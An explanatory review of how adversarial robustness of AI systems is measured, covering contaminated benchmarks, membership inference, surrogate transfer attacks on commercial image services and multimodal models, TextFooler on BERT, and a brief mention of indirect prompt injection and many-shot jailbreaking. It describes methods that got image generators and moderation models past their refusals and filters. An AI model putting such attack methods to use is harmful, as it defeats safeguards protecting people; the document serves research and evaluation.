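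The dates in a dataset can be wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues used the modification date of each app's code file, which AndroZoo's maintainers recommended. Attackers can easily change this date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also reappears. When Chow and colleagues sampled apps from the same years using AndroZoo as it was in 2019 and as it was in 2025, they got different mixtures of malware families. They recommend dating each app by when a store published it.

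### Test items in training data

Dataset makers usually put their data on the web, and people copy examples into code repositories, articles and forum posts. Companies that collect web pages to train language models may collect these copies too. Developers also sometimes train on public test collections deliberately. For example, OLMo 2's developers included some problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of mathematics problems, in the language model's public training data and left others out.

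Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test items. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took every run of 13 consecutive words or word pieces in each text and calculated the share that also occurs in OLMo 2's training data. They treated a text as new if this share was below 20 per cent. An earlier benchmark, MIMIR, allowed up to 80 per cent.

This method finds copies but can miss rewordings. A review of 100 words contains 88 runs of 13 words. Changing one word in the middle breaks 13 of them, so the overlap is still 85 per cent. Changing every thirteenth word, seven in all, breaks every run, and the overlap falls to zero even if the review means the same. A translated review would also pass as new.

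Exposure to a test's prompts can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse 500 published harmful requests. The attack success rate on those requests would then be near zero, even if the chatbot answers most of them after slight rewording. A filter can also seem more effective than it is if its designers keep every change that stops the published attacks, since real attackers can use others.

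Exposure can also make a model seem less safe. Suppose a classifier labels 85 per cent of new reviews correctly but has memorised the correct labels for all the public ones. Replacing a word with a harmless synonym may stop it from recognising a public review, and its accuracy could fall to the usual 85 per cent. Researchers would record an attack success rate of up to 15 per cent for edits that exploit no particular weakness. With new reviews, they would normally exclude the 15 per cent that the classifier mislabels before any edit.

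Whether exposure affects a result depends on both the model and the dataset. The 2018 BERT cannot have memorised a dataset that appeared in 2020, but a newer production model might have. The two could then get different scores on that dataset even if they were equally easy to fool on new inputs.

### How membership inference benchmarks failed

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot search it for test items. They can instead try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text, which is called membership inference. A language model usually assigns higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on than to those of a similar new text. The simplest attack labels a text as training data if its probability is above a set threshold. Researchers also use membership inference to measure privacy leaks and to look for copyrighted works.

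To evaluate such an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). If someone splits a collection at random before training, the two groups differ only by chance and in whether the model trained on them. For models with undisclosed training data, researchers have to assemble the groups afterwards. In the WikiMIA benchmark, for example, the members come from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and the non-members from pages written from 2023 onwards.

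Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" methods that never consulted a model. One simply looked for dates in each text and called the text a member if the latest was before 2023. It found 52.3 per cent of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, while the best published attack found 43.2. A classifier that used only the words in each text did better still. Das and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the labelled texts and tested it on the rest, where it found 94.7 per cent of members. On every dataset, a blind method beat the best published attack:

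| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Best blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
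| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Several teams tried to avoid such differences when they built their datasets, but some remained. One team compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a formatting command for a conference whose deadline fell that month. The Gutenberg dataset contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website that hosts them had changed the format of the links in its prefaces. In LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English, which removed unusual characters that remained in some members' captions.

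A useful attack has to get information from the model beyond what the texts alone reveal, and these benchmarks cannot show whether the published attacks do. The results do not show that the attacks get no such information, because the blind classifiers were trained on labelled examples, which many attacks do not use, and on three datasets they scored higher by less than one percentage point. An attack's success against a company's chatbot on WikiMIA is therefore not good evidence that the chatbot leaks its training data.

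### Repaired benchmarks

Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers had divided the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can fail too. For some of these models, the developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the test set, so repeated documents remained more common among non-members. MIMIR excludes test texts that overlap with the training data, which also makes the groups differ. On some of these splits, a classifier that used only the words reached an AUC of 86 per cent.

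Wang and colleagues instead separated members from non-members by the order of training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, shuffled their data and saved copies of each model during training. Wang and colleagues took the copies from step 97,000 of 143,000, and drew members from the data used before that step and non-members from the data used after it. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 49.0 and 50.5 per cent, as expected when the groups are alike. Six published attacks on five sizes of Pythia scored between 48.7 and 51.3 per cent, none significantly better than guessing. The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so the test could have missed a small leak. Wang and colleagues also left out a stronger attack that has succeeded against language models elsewhere but takes a great deal of computation, because it requires training many other models for comparison.

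Shi and colleagues matched OLMo 2's members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier scored 50 per cent, and the best attacks averaged 68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other texts. On general training data, the best attack that needed no labelled examples averaged only 59 per cent. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs moved by up to 42 points. A possible flaw is that they removed non-members that overlapped with the training data but kept members that occurred there more than once.

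A blind check can only find the differences it tests for. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent benchmarks it examined, but judged LAION-MI mostly unaffected. Its checks included image texture, whereas Das and colleagues had found signs of translation in LAION-MI's captions.

Even on matched data, an AUC of 68 per cent is too low to show whether a production model trained on a particular test item, so researchers who suspect that it did usually need new or unpublished test items.

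### Refreshed test sets

Splitting data by date suits malware detectors, because the product has to handle new apps, but it invalidates a membership test, because the two groups should differ only in whether the model trained on them, not also in age. Changes over time also complicate refreshed test sets, which are made from items that appeared after a model's training ended. The model can't have seen those items in training, but any difference from its score on the old set may reflect changes in the world.

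An older model can help to separate the effect of exposure to old prompts during training from the difference in difficulty between old and new prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10 per cent of old attack prompts and 25 per cent of new ones. Another chatbot, trained before anyone published either set, fails on 20 and 27 per cent. The new prompts seem to be about 7 points harder, so exposure would account for the other 8 points of the first chatbot's 15-point gap. This assumes that the new prompts are harder for both chatbots by the same amount, which may be false if one has better general defences.

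New items can also have less reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their dataset at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. A malware test set from last month would contain few items that a detector had trained on, but it would have more wrong labels than an older one. If its makers published it, it would also age as older ones have.

### Withheld data and the NIST programme

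Organisers can also keep the test data private and run the tests themselves. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) explains in its road map that data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

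The first three tests cover quantum devices, genomics and events in videos, so none is a security evaluation. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting a model's results to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible as the collection grows. Withholding a dataset prevents developers from training on it, but does not make it representative or stop it from ageing. A submitted model may also lack the filters and human checks used with it in a product.

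Developers can still adapt to hidden data if they receive a score after every attempt. Suppose a company submits 100 versions of a filter that each let through 20 per cent of attacks on average, and the organiser tests each version on a hidden set of 400 attacks. The results would typically vary by about 2 percentage points by chance, and the best version would probably let through near 15 per cent. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this effect.

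Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Engelen and colleagues could correct CICIDS2017 because they had the original network packets and the program that processed them. Two of the eight datasets Das and colleagues used were not public, so they had to rebuild them from published descriptions, which makes those comparisons less exact. If NIST's data contained a cue like the changed web links in Gutenberg, outsiders would see only the resulting scores. NIST's road map does not provide for outside audits or publishing the data later.

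Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing how they collected and labelled the data, along with the scores of blind methods on it. They can also replace the test set regularly and release the old one. Outsiders could then check past results without exposing the current test, although they would find any errors only after people had relied on the scores. If the test items are working attacks, organisers would also have to delay the release until companies had fixed the weaknesses. In that case, giving independent auditors confidential access may be better.

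## When an attack built on one model works on another

Even a study that uses recent, correctly labelled data can test a different model from the one in the product. Attackers who cannot see the product's parameters have the same problem, so they build the attack on another model, called a surrogate, and rely on it to transfer to the product.

### Why an attack can transfer

Suppose an attacker wants a commercial photo service to mislabel a picture of a baseball. They download an image classifier to use as the surrogate, and perhaps train it further on similar pictures. The loss measures how wrong the surrogate is about the picture, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the picture increases. The attacker can calculate the gradient because they have the surrogate's parameters. They change the colour values in the directions that raise the loss,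 then submit the altered picture to the service.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the change in one step:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(g_S), where g_S = ∇ₓL_S(x, c)

Here x is the original picture, c is its correct label, L_S is the surrogate's loss and g_S is the gradient of that loss. The sign function keeps only whether each number in g_S is positive or negative, so every colour value moves up or down by ε. Iterative methods such as PGD (projected gradient descent) take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

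If the change is small, the loss of the target, the model inside the service, changes by roughly the amount that its own gradient g_T predicts:

L_T(x̂) ≈ L_T(x) + ε Σᵢ g_T,i · sign(g_S,i)

Changing a colour value raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if they don't. If w is the share of the total absolute value of g_T at places where the signs agree, the attack raises the target's loss by (2w − 1) times as much as a white-box FGSM attack would. At w = 0.5 it has no effect. At w = 0.6 it is one fifth as strong, which may still be enough if the white-box attack would raise the loss far more than is needed to cause a mistake. For the same w, a target with a larger gradient is easier to fool. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) report that Demontis and colleagues had found both effects in earlier experiments, and they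 confirmed the effect of gradient size using a model of their own.

This argument holds only close to the original picture. Gradients change as the picture changes, so a large step, or a long series of small ones, can keep raising the surrogate's loss after it has stopped raising the target's. A higher loss also doesn't guarantee a different answer. Services may shrink or compress a picture before classifying it, which can erase part of the change. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, changes that move the surrogate towards that answer must also move the target towards it.

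### Four commercial image services in 2022

Mao and colleagues tested whether laboratory findings about transfer held for Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. The two tasks were recognising objects from ten classes of ImageNet, a public photograph collection, and classifying faces from the public Adience collection as male or female. Google's service did not offer the second task.

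Mao and colleagues trained surrogate models of three designs (ResNet, VGG and Inception), with ResNet at three depths. Some surrogates started from parameters already trained on all of ImageNet (pretraining). Some were also trained on randomly transformed pictures or on adversarial examples. Combined with nine attack algorithms, these choices gave 180 settings. The researchers altered the same 200 pictures in each setting, producing 36,000 adversarial examples per task. No colour value changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of this size can leave faint visible noise, so they describe the experiment as a stress test.

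Laboratory classifiers usually choose one label from a fixed list, which makes success easy to define. The commercial services returned several labels with confidence scores, from lists that did not match ImageNet's. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7 per cent, "Sphere" at 86.7 and "Baseball" at 78.9, so counting only the top label would have marked the answer wrong. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class on each service. They ignored labels with confidence below 50 per cent for AWS and Google and below 10 per cent for Alibaba and Baidu.

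They then calculated two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of altered pictures for which the service returned no acceptable label for the original class. The matching rate is the share for which it returned a label for the wrong class the surrogate had chosen. A picture can count as matched without being misclassified, because a service may return labels for both classes. The table gives averages for the ResNet surrogates, which are the rates an attacker could expect from picking among these settings at random.

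| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Female faces labelled male | Male faces labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | | |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These figures are historical, since the companies have had at least four years to replace the models behind the services. At the time, no service was the most resistant to every kind of attack. Alibaba had the lowest misclassification rate for objects but nearly the highest matching rate. The choice of service explained 64.5 per cent of the variance in the misclassification rate, more than any choice the attacker could make, although part of this may reflect the services' different thresholds and label lists. The transfer rate for one service was therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another.

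Some of the measured success may have come from noise alone. In a follow-up test, Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1 at random, and tried up to 1,000 patterns on each picture until one fooled the surrogate. They used no gradients. For a random pattern, the first-order argument predicts no rise in the target's loss on average. Yet the services misclassified more of these pictures than the average in the table:

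| Service | Random noise | FGSM on ResNet (estimate) | FGSM on VGG-16 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39% | 31% | 45% |
| Baidu | 37% | 27% | 42% |
| Alibaba | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| AWS | 17% | 15% | 29% |

The estimates are approximate because they are sums of coefficients from Mao and colleagues' regressions, for ResNet without pretraining and VGG-16 with it. They suggest that gradients from a well-chosen surrogate helped, but that equally strong noise would have caused many of the mistakes anyway. The misclassification rate also includes any pictures that a service would have mislabelled unaltered. To measure transfer itself, researchers need to subtract the error rates on the original pictures and on equally noisy ones.

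### Which laboratory conclusions held

Mao and colleagues compared six published conclusions with their own results on the four services. In the table, CW stands for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the services | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM transfers at least as well as PGD, and PGD at least as well as CW | One-step attacks did better than iterative ones, and CW did poorly | Held |
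| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Both had success rates significantly above zero | Partly held |
| A larger maximum change to each colour value improves transfer | The overall size of the change mattered much more than the maximum | Partly held |
| Simpler surrogates are better | A surrogate of middling depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones | Failed |
| Attacks made on VGG models transfer widely, while most others work only on similar designs | No design was best throughout | Failed |
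| Transfer improves as the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label pulls further ahead of the runner-up | Often no improvement. The gap in probabilities was a better predictor | Failed |

A laboratory finding can fail on a production system for reasons other than the move to production. When Mao and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 model on their own machines, a ResNet of middling depth was again the best surrogate, so commercial deployment cannot explain that result. They also measured complexity differently from the earlier study, by counting layers and parameters in much larger networks. Demontis and colleagues had defined it by how irregularly a model's loss varies, and their largest neural network had two layers. On the face task, Mao and colleagues' shallowest ResNet worked best, which fits the earlier conclusion.

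Pretraining made the surrogates about 5 per cent more accurate, but on the object task it lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised the matching rate by about the same amount. A surrogate can thus become more like the target for one purpose and less like it for another. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a surrogate will fail in similar ways to the target.

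### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Recent attacks on them use CLIP, a family of public encoders that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a fitting caption. The attacker alters a source picture until the encoders give it nearly the same list as another picture or a phrase. People still see the source picture, but a commercial model may describe the other one. The attacker doesn't need to know the commercial model's labels.

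In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They used a method proposed in 2016 to show the least an attacker could achieve. In most tests they changed colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about a third of the limit that Mao and colleagues allowed.

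Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used a newer attack on 24 models, with a limit of 16. They paired 1,000 source pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks with 1,000 pictures from the MS COCO collection. Each model captioned both the altered picture and the picture it was altered to imitate. A language model scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.5.

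| Study | Models | Altered pictures | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 8 photographs of historical events, 5 queries each | The model calls the event fake | 37.5–100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 90 portraits of public figures | The model names the person the attacker chose | 22.2–54.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | The same 90 portraits | The model fails to name the right person | 84.4–95.6% |
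| Zhang and colleagues | 3 image generators | 100 explicit pictures | The generator accepts a request that it refused for the originals | 82–94% |
| Nie and colleagues | 10 commercial models | 1,000 | Caption similarity above 0.5 | 62.3–85.7% |
| Nie and colleagues | 14 other widely used models | 1,000 | Caption similarity above 0.5 | 49.2–95.5% |

The two portrait rows use the same pictures, so the difference between them shows how much the definition of success matters. Stopping a model from recognising someone is far easier than making it name a chosen person. The historical photographs are weaker evidence, because five queries about one picture are not five independent tests. Zhang and colleagues also chose the pictures by hand, so their rates do not measure success on arbitrary pairs.

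In some tests the attack changed what the whole product did, not just how it described a picture. Google's image generator refused to depict ten public figures smoking by a pool, but it accepted 86 of 100 such requests when the input pictures were altered. In a sample the researchers checked, most of the generated pictures showed the right person and the rest showed only a resemblance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack worked on the part of the system that approves requests, while the part that draws the picture still followed the visible original. Two commercial detectors of explicit pictures also classified altered explicit pictures as neutral.

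Nie and colleagues tested moderation by asking two models whether pictures from a public collection were unsafe. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64 per cent of pictures without reasoning and 70 per cent with high reasoning effort.

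The attacks also had weaknesses. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model they tested read the text and avoided the mistake. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but failed if the user asked what the article said about the person. Attacks on pictures of medicine packets needed a limit of 32 because the models could read the packaging. With a limit of 4, almost no attack made a model name the chosen person. The changes were sometimes visible, and long answers could reveal what the model had recognised in the image.

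### Why the new attacks transfer better

The rise from Mao and colleagues' 2022 figures to the 2026 ones does not measure how much more vulnerable products have become. The targets, attacks, surrogates and definitions of success all changed. Nie and colleagues' experiments can separate out the effect of the attack, because they tried seven methods on the same ten commercial models with the same limit on changes:

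| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| COA | 0.6% |
| AnyAttack | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0% |
| MPCAttack | 64.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% |
| O-Attack (Nie and colleagues) | 77.1% |

M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack all used the same three CLIP encoders, so the difference between 36.2 and 77.1 per cent comes from how they used them. Researchers who tested these products only with COA or AnyAttack, both from 2025, might have concluded that commercial models resist transfer, but a low transfer rate shows only that a particular attack failed.

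The way attacks are computed has also changed since 2022. One-step attacks transferred best to the four image services that year, whereas Zhang and colleagues' success rates kept rising over thousands of small steps, mostly in the first 10,000. They did not compare their attacks with FGSM, a one-step method. Still, the advantage of one-step attacks, which was the one laboratory conclusion that held fully in 2022, is not a safe guide to attacks on encoders.

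An attack transfers only if the surrogate and the target have something in common. Commercial products may contain CLIP or a closely related model, which would fit the 95.5 per cent success rate on LLaVA v1.6, an open model with a CLIP visual encoder. But companies do not usually disclose their encoders, and O-Attack succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on models from ten different developers. If transfer required a shared encoder, the rates would probably be very high on some models and close to zero on others.

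Attacks may transfer between models because overlapping training data taught their encoders similar features. Nie and colleagues gave 1,000 captioned pictures to CLIP encoders and to two open multimodal models, LLaVA and InternVL, and compared how the models' inner layers represented them. Some layers near the end represented the pictures similarly across models, which may help an attack transfer. But this similarity could come from similar training data, similar designs or the shared task of describing pictures. Nie and colleagues also could not compare the commercial models' inner layers, because they had no access to them.

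Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacks add recognisable features to the picture. When they altered random noise to match a phrase about a celebrity smoking, the result contained a visible smoking figure and fragments of the words. A model might recognise such features even if it shares no component or training data with CLIP.

If attacks transfer because models share an encoder, a company could stop much of the transfer by training its own. That would help less if they transfer because every company collects the same training data from the web, and hardly at all if the altered pictures contain features that any capable model should detect. Researchers could test these explanations on open models by training encoders of one design on separate data and encoders of different designs on the same data, then measuring transfer between each pair.

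### What "state of the art" says about an untested product

A "state-of-the-art" attack is one that beat the other attacks in a particular comparison. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, claim consistently better transfer than seven earlier methods on 12 models. Nie and colleagues claim the same against six earlier methods on 24 models, but those six do not include Wang and colleagues' attack. Both teams took their images from the same two public datasets, so neither result shows how the attacks would perform on images such as medical scans or screenshots full of text.

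Even when an attack outperforms others, its success rate on a new product is uncertain. O-Attack's success rate ranged from 62.3 to 85.7 per cent on the ten commercial models, but was only 49.2 per cent on Seed 2.0, one of the other 14 models. It was still the best attack there, as none of the others exceeded 23.4 per cent. Testing a model on a thousand pictures gives a precise rate for that model, but doesn't show how much rates vary between models.

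A product's name may not identify the exact model. Nie and colleagues list "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1", and cite documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues tested larger models with the same version numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's behavior can also vary with the request. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify the person in an altered article about a drug arrest, but named the wrong person every time when given an altered article about an actor's death.

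Even when one kind of image attack transfers well, others may not. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which pictures designed to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions transferred unreliably. Those attacks have to control what the model does with a picture, whereas the attacks in the table only change what it perceives.

### Products that contain the open model

If a product contains the open model itself, an attacker may not need an attack that transfers from another model. The company may also inherit faults in the surrounding code. *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, a November 2023 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, examined the published code of YOLOv7, which people had copied more than 3,000 times. The report's summary lists 11 vulnerabilities, while its main text counts 12 security issues, five of them severe.

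The most notable flaw was that the program ran parts of its configuration files, which describe the model's structure, as code without checking them first. An attacker who persuaded a company to load a doctored file could run their own software on the company's machine. Model and dataset files posed a similar risk because YOLOv7 stored them in a format called pickle, which can run code when opened. Developers often download such files from public websites. An attacker could exploit these flaws without fooling the detector, and a patch on a stop sign would not trigger them.

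Trail of Bits contacted YOLOv7's maintainers repeatedly between May and July 2023 but received no reply, and the flaws were still there when it published the report. It advised companies not to use the code in critical applications, while noting that academic prototypes are not meant to be production-ready. Even if the maintainers had fixed the original, every existing copy would have needed its own update.

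Whether a product inherits a fault depends on whether the fault lies in the code, in the weights (the model's parameters) or in behaviour that further training can change:

| Finding about the open model | When it applies to the product | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the code | The product, or a machine used to build it, runs that code, and an attacker can supply the input that triggers it | Inspect the software versions and trace where its files come from |
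| A flaw in the weights | The product uses the same weights and prepares and runs inputs in the same way | Compare the weight files and repeat the attack on the deployed version |
| A behaviour after fine-tuning | It may become stronger, weaker or disappear | Test the fine-tuned model again |

A flaw in the code does not depend on what the model has learned. A company that retrains YOLOv7 on its own photographs still has the flaw if it loads files with the original program, while one that runs the original weights in different software may avoid it. Because a code flaw is either present and reachable or not, a survey of other products cannot show whether a given product is vulnerable, and an attack success rate would have little meaning.

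Flaws in a model's weights include adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool the model, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted before its release. Both can carry over exactly to an unchanged copy, but even identical weights can behave differently after deployment. YOLOv7's developers provided a way to convert the model by tracing, which runs it on a sample input and records the operations. The recording can miss steps that the model would take only for other inputs. Trail of Bits found an input for which the original and traced versions gave different outputs. It warned that an attacker could publish a model that misbehaves only after tracing, which a test of the untraced model would not reveal.

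Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an attack's success rate may be higher or lower on the fine-tuned model than on the public one. The amount of change depends on which parts the company trains. For their own surrogates, Mao and colleagues trained only the last layer of pretrained models for objects, but retrained the whole model for faces. If a company trains only the last layer of a public model, an attacker can download an exact copy of all the other layers and look for pictures that confuse them. If the company retrains the whole model, the public version is only a surrogate, though perhaps a very close one. The same applies to companies that fine-tune public text encoders as filters.

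## From BERT to deployed text systems

The attack on film reviews in the opening example closely resembles TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. The attacker has black-box access and sees a label and a confidence score for each text they submit.

### How TextFooler works

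TextFooler first deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. It skips words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would damage the grammar. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 possible synonyms whose vectors (lists of numbers that reflect a word's meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's vector. Identical vectors score 1. It then keeps only the synonyms that are the same part of speech as the original word.

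The program then tries each synonym in the sentence. A separate encoder compares the new sentence with the old one, and the program rejects the synonym if the two are not similar enough. If any remaining synonyms change the classifier's label, the program uses whichever of them keeps the sentence most similar to the old one. If none do, it uses the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

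Jin and colleagues attacked the smaller BERT, fine-tuned separately for each task, on 1,000 test texts per dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Favourable or unfavourable film review (one sentence) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | The same, for whole reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | Favourable or unfavourable business review | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
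| AG's News | Topic of a news item | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | Real or fake article | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | The same, for more varied texts | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

The accuracy after the attack is calculated over all texts, including those that BERT mislabelled before the attack. Of the MR reviews that BERT first labelled correctly, the attack succeeded on (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0, or 86.6 per cent.

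These averages can hide differences that matter to an attacker. On the Fake News dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real, which is what someone spreading false stories needs.

The altered reviews also transferred poorly. WordCNN, an older kind of classifier, correctly labelled 84.1 per cent of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, against 89.2 per cent of ordinary reviews. An attacker would therefore do much better querying the film website's own classifier than reusing texts that fooled BERT. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where InferSent, another older model, fell from 84.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary texts to 58.2 per cent on those that had fooled BERT.

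### Did the altered texts keep their meaning?

An altered review is a valid adversarial example only if the original label is still correct. Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered MR sentences that had fooled an older classifier, not BERT. The raters gave the original and altered versions the same label 92 per cent of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

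Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought that "similar" was too vague, because sentences that differ by only a few words can mean different things. They asked judges to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 they required, though an average doesn't show what share of the texts kept their meaning. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label to unfavourable, which seems reasonable.

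A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) tested a range of attacks and similarly found that most fooled the classifiers, but the texts were often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the attack, raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and rejecting any change that introduced a grammatical error.

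| Dataset | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, stricter limits | Meaning preserved, original limits | Meaning preserved, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | | |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | | |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on IMDB from 13.9 to 87.1 per cent, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0 per cent. An attacker who doesn't mind bad grammar therefore gains little. A more thorough search raised the success rate on MR only from 10.6 to 12.0 per cent and needed about 160 times as many queries.

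For the film website, where people must still read the altered review as praise, the 86.6 per cent rate is too high because it counts texts whose meaning changed. The 10.6 per cent rate may be too low because such strict limits probably exclude some changes that readers would accept. Both rates cover only word swaps, so an attacker who rewrote whole sentences might do better.

### A classifier compared with a language-model product

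Many current products use a language model to write answers or carry out tasks. They differ from the BERT classifier in several ways:

| Element | BERT classifier | Language-model product | Does the BERT result still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One label from a fixed list | Free text or actions | Partly, when the product sorts or judges texts |
| Instructions | None, because training fixes the task | Instructions from the developer and user | Not to attacks that override instructions |
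| Context | One short text or pair of texts | Long conversations and documents | Not to attacks that need a long input |
| Size | 110 million parameters | Usually billions, often undisclosed | The rate may be higher or lower |
| Safety training | None | Training to refuse harmful requests | Not to attacks on refusals |
| Filters | None | Other models may check inputs and outputs | Yes, if a filter is a similar classifier |
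| Tools | None | The model may search, run code or send messages | Only to the misreading of a text, not to its consequences |

The difference in output changes what counts as a successful attack. When a company asks a chatbot whether a review is favourable, researchers can still check the label, but when an attacker asks for dangerous instructions, someone has to decide whether the answer actually provides them. Researchers often leave this decision to another language model, which can also make mistakes.

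A language model also receives its instructions and the text it is working on in the same input. An attacker can hide a command in a web page that the model may obey, which is called indirect prompt injection. BERT has no instructions to override, so testing it cannot reveal this weakness. Long inputs create another weakness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Anil and colleagues, who got leading chatbots to break their rules by filling the input with examples of bad behaviour. More examples worked better, but BERT's limit of 512 word pieces leaves little room for them.

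Giving a model tools changes the harm an error can do more than it changes the error itself. A chatbot that misreads a review might only write a poor summary, but one that can issue refunds might pay the wrong person. The harm then depends on what the company allows the model to do without human approval.

### Do small models predict large ones?

If robustness changed steadily with size, researchers could test several small models and extrapolate to a product. Howe and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using classifiers built from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten word pieces to add to the end of a text.

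On IMDB reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. But on spam emails, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, which is about the size of the smaller BERT. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

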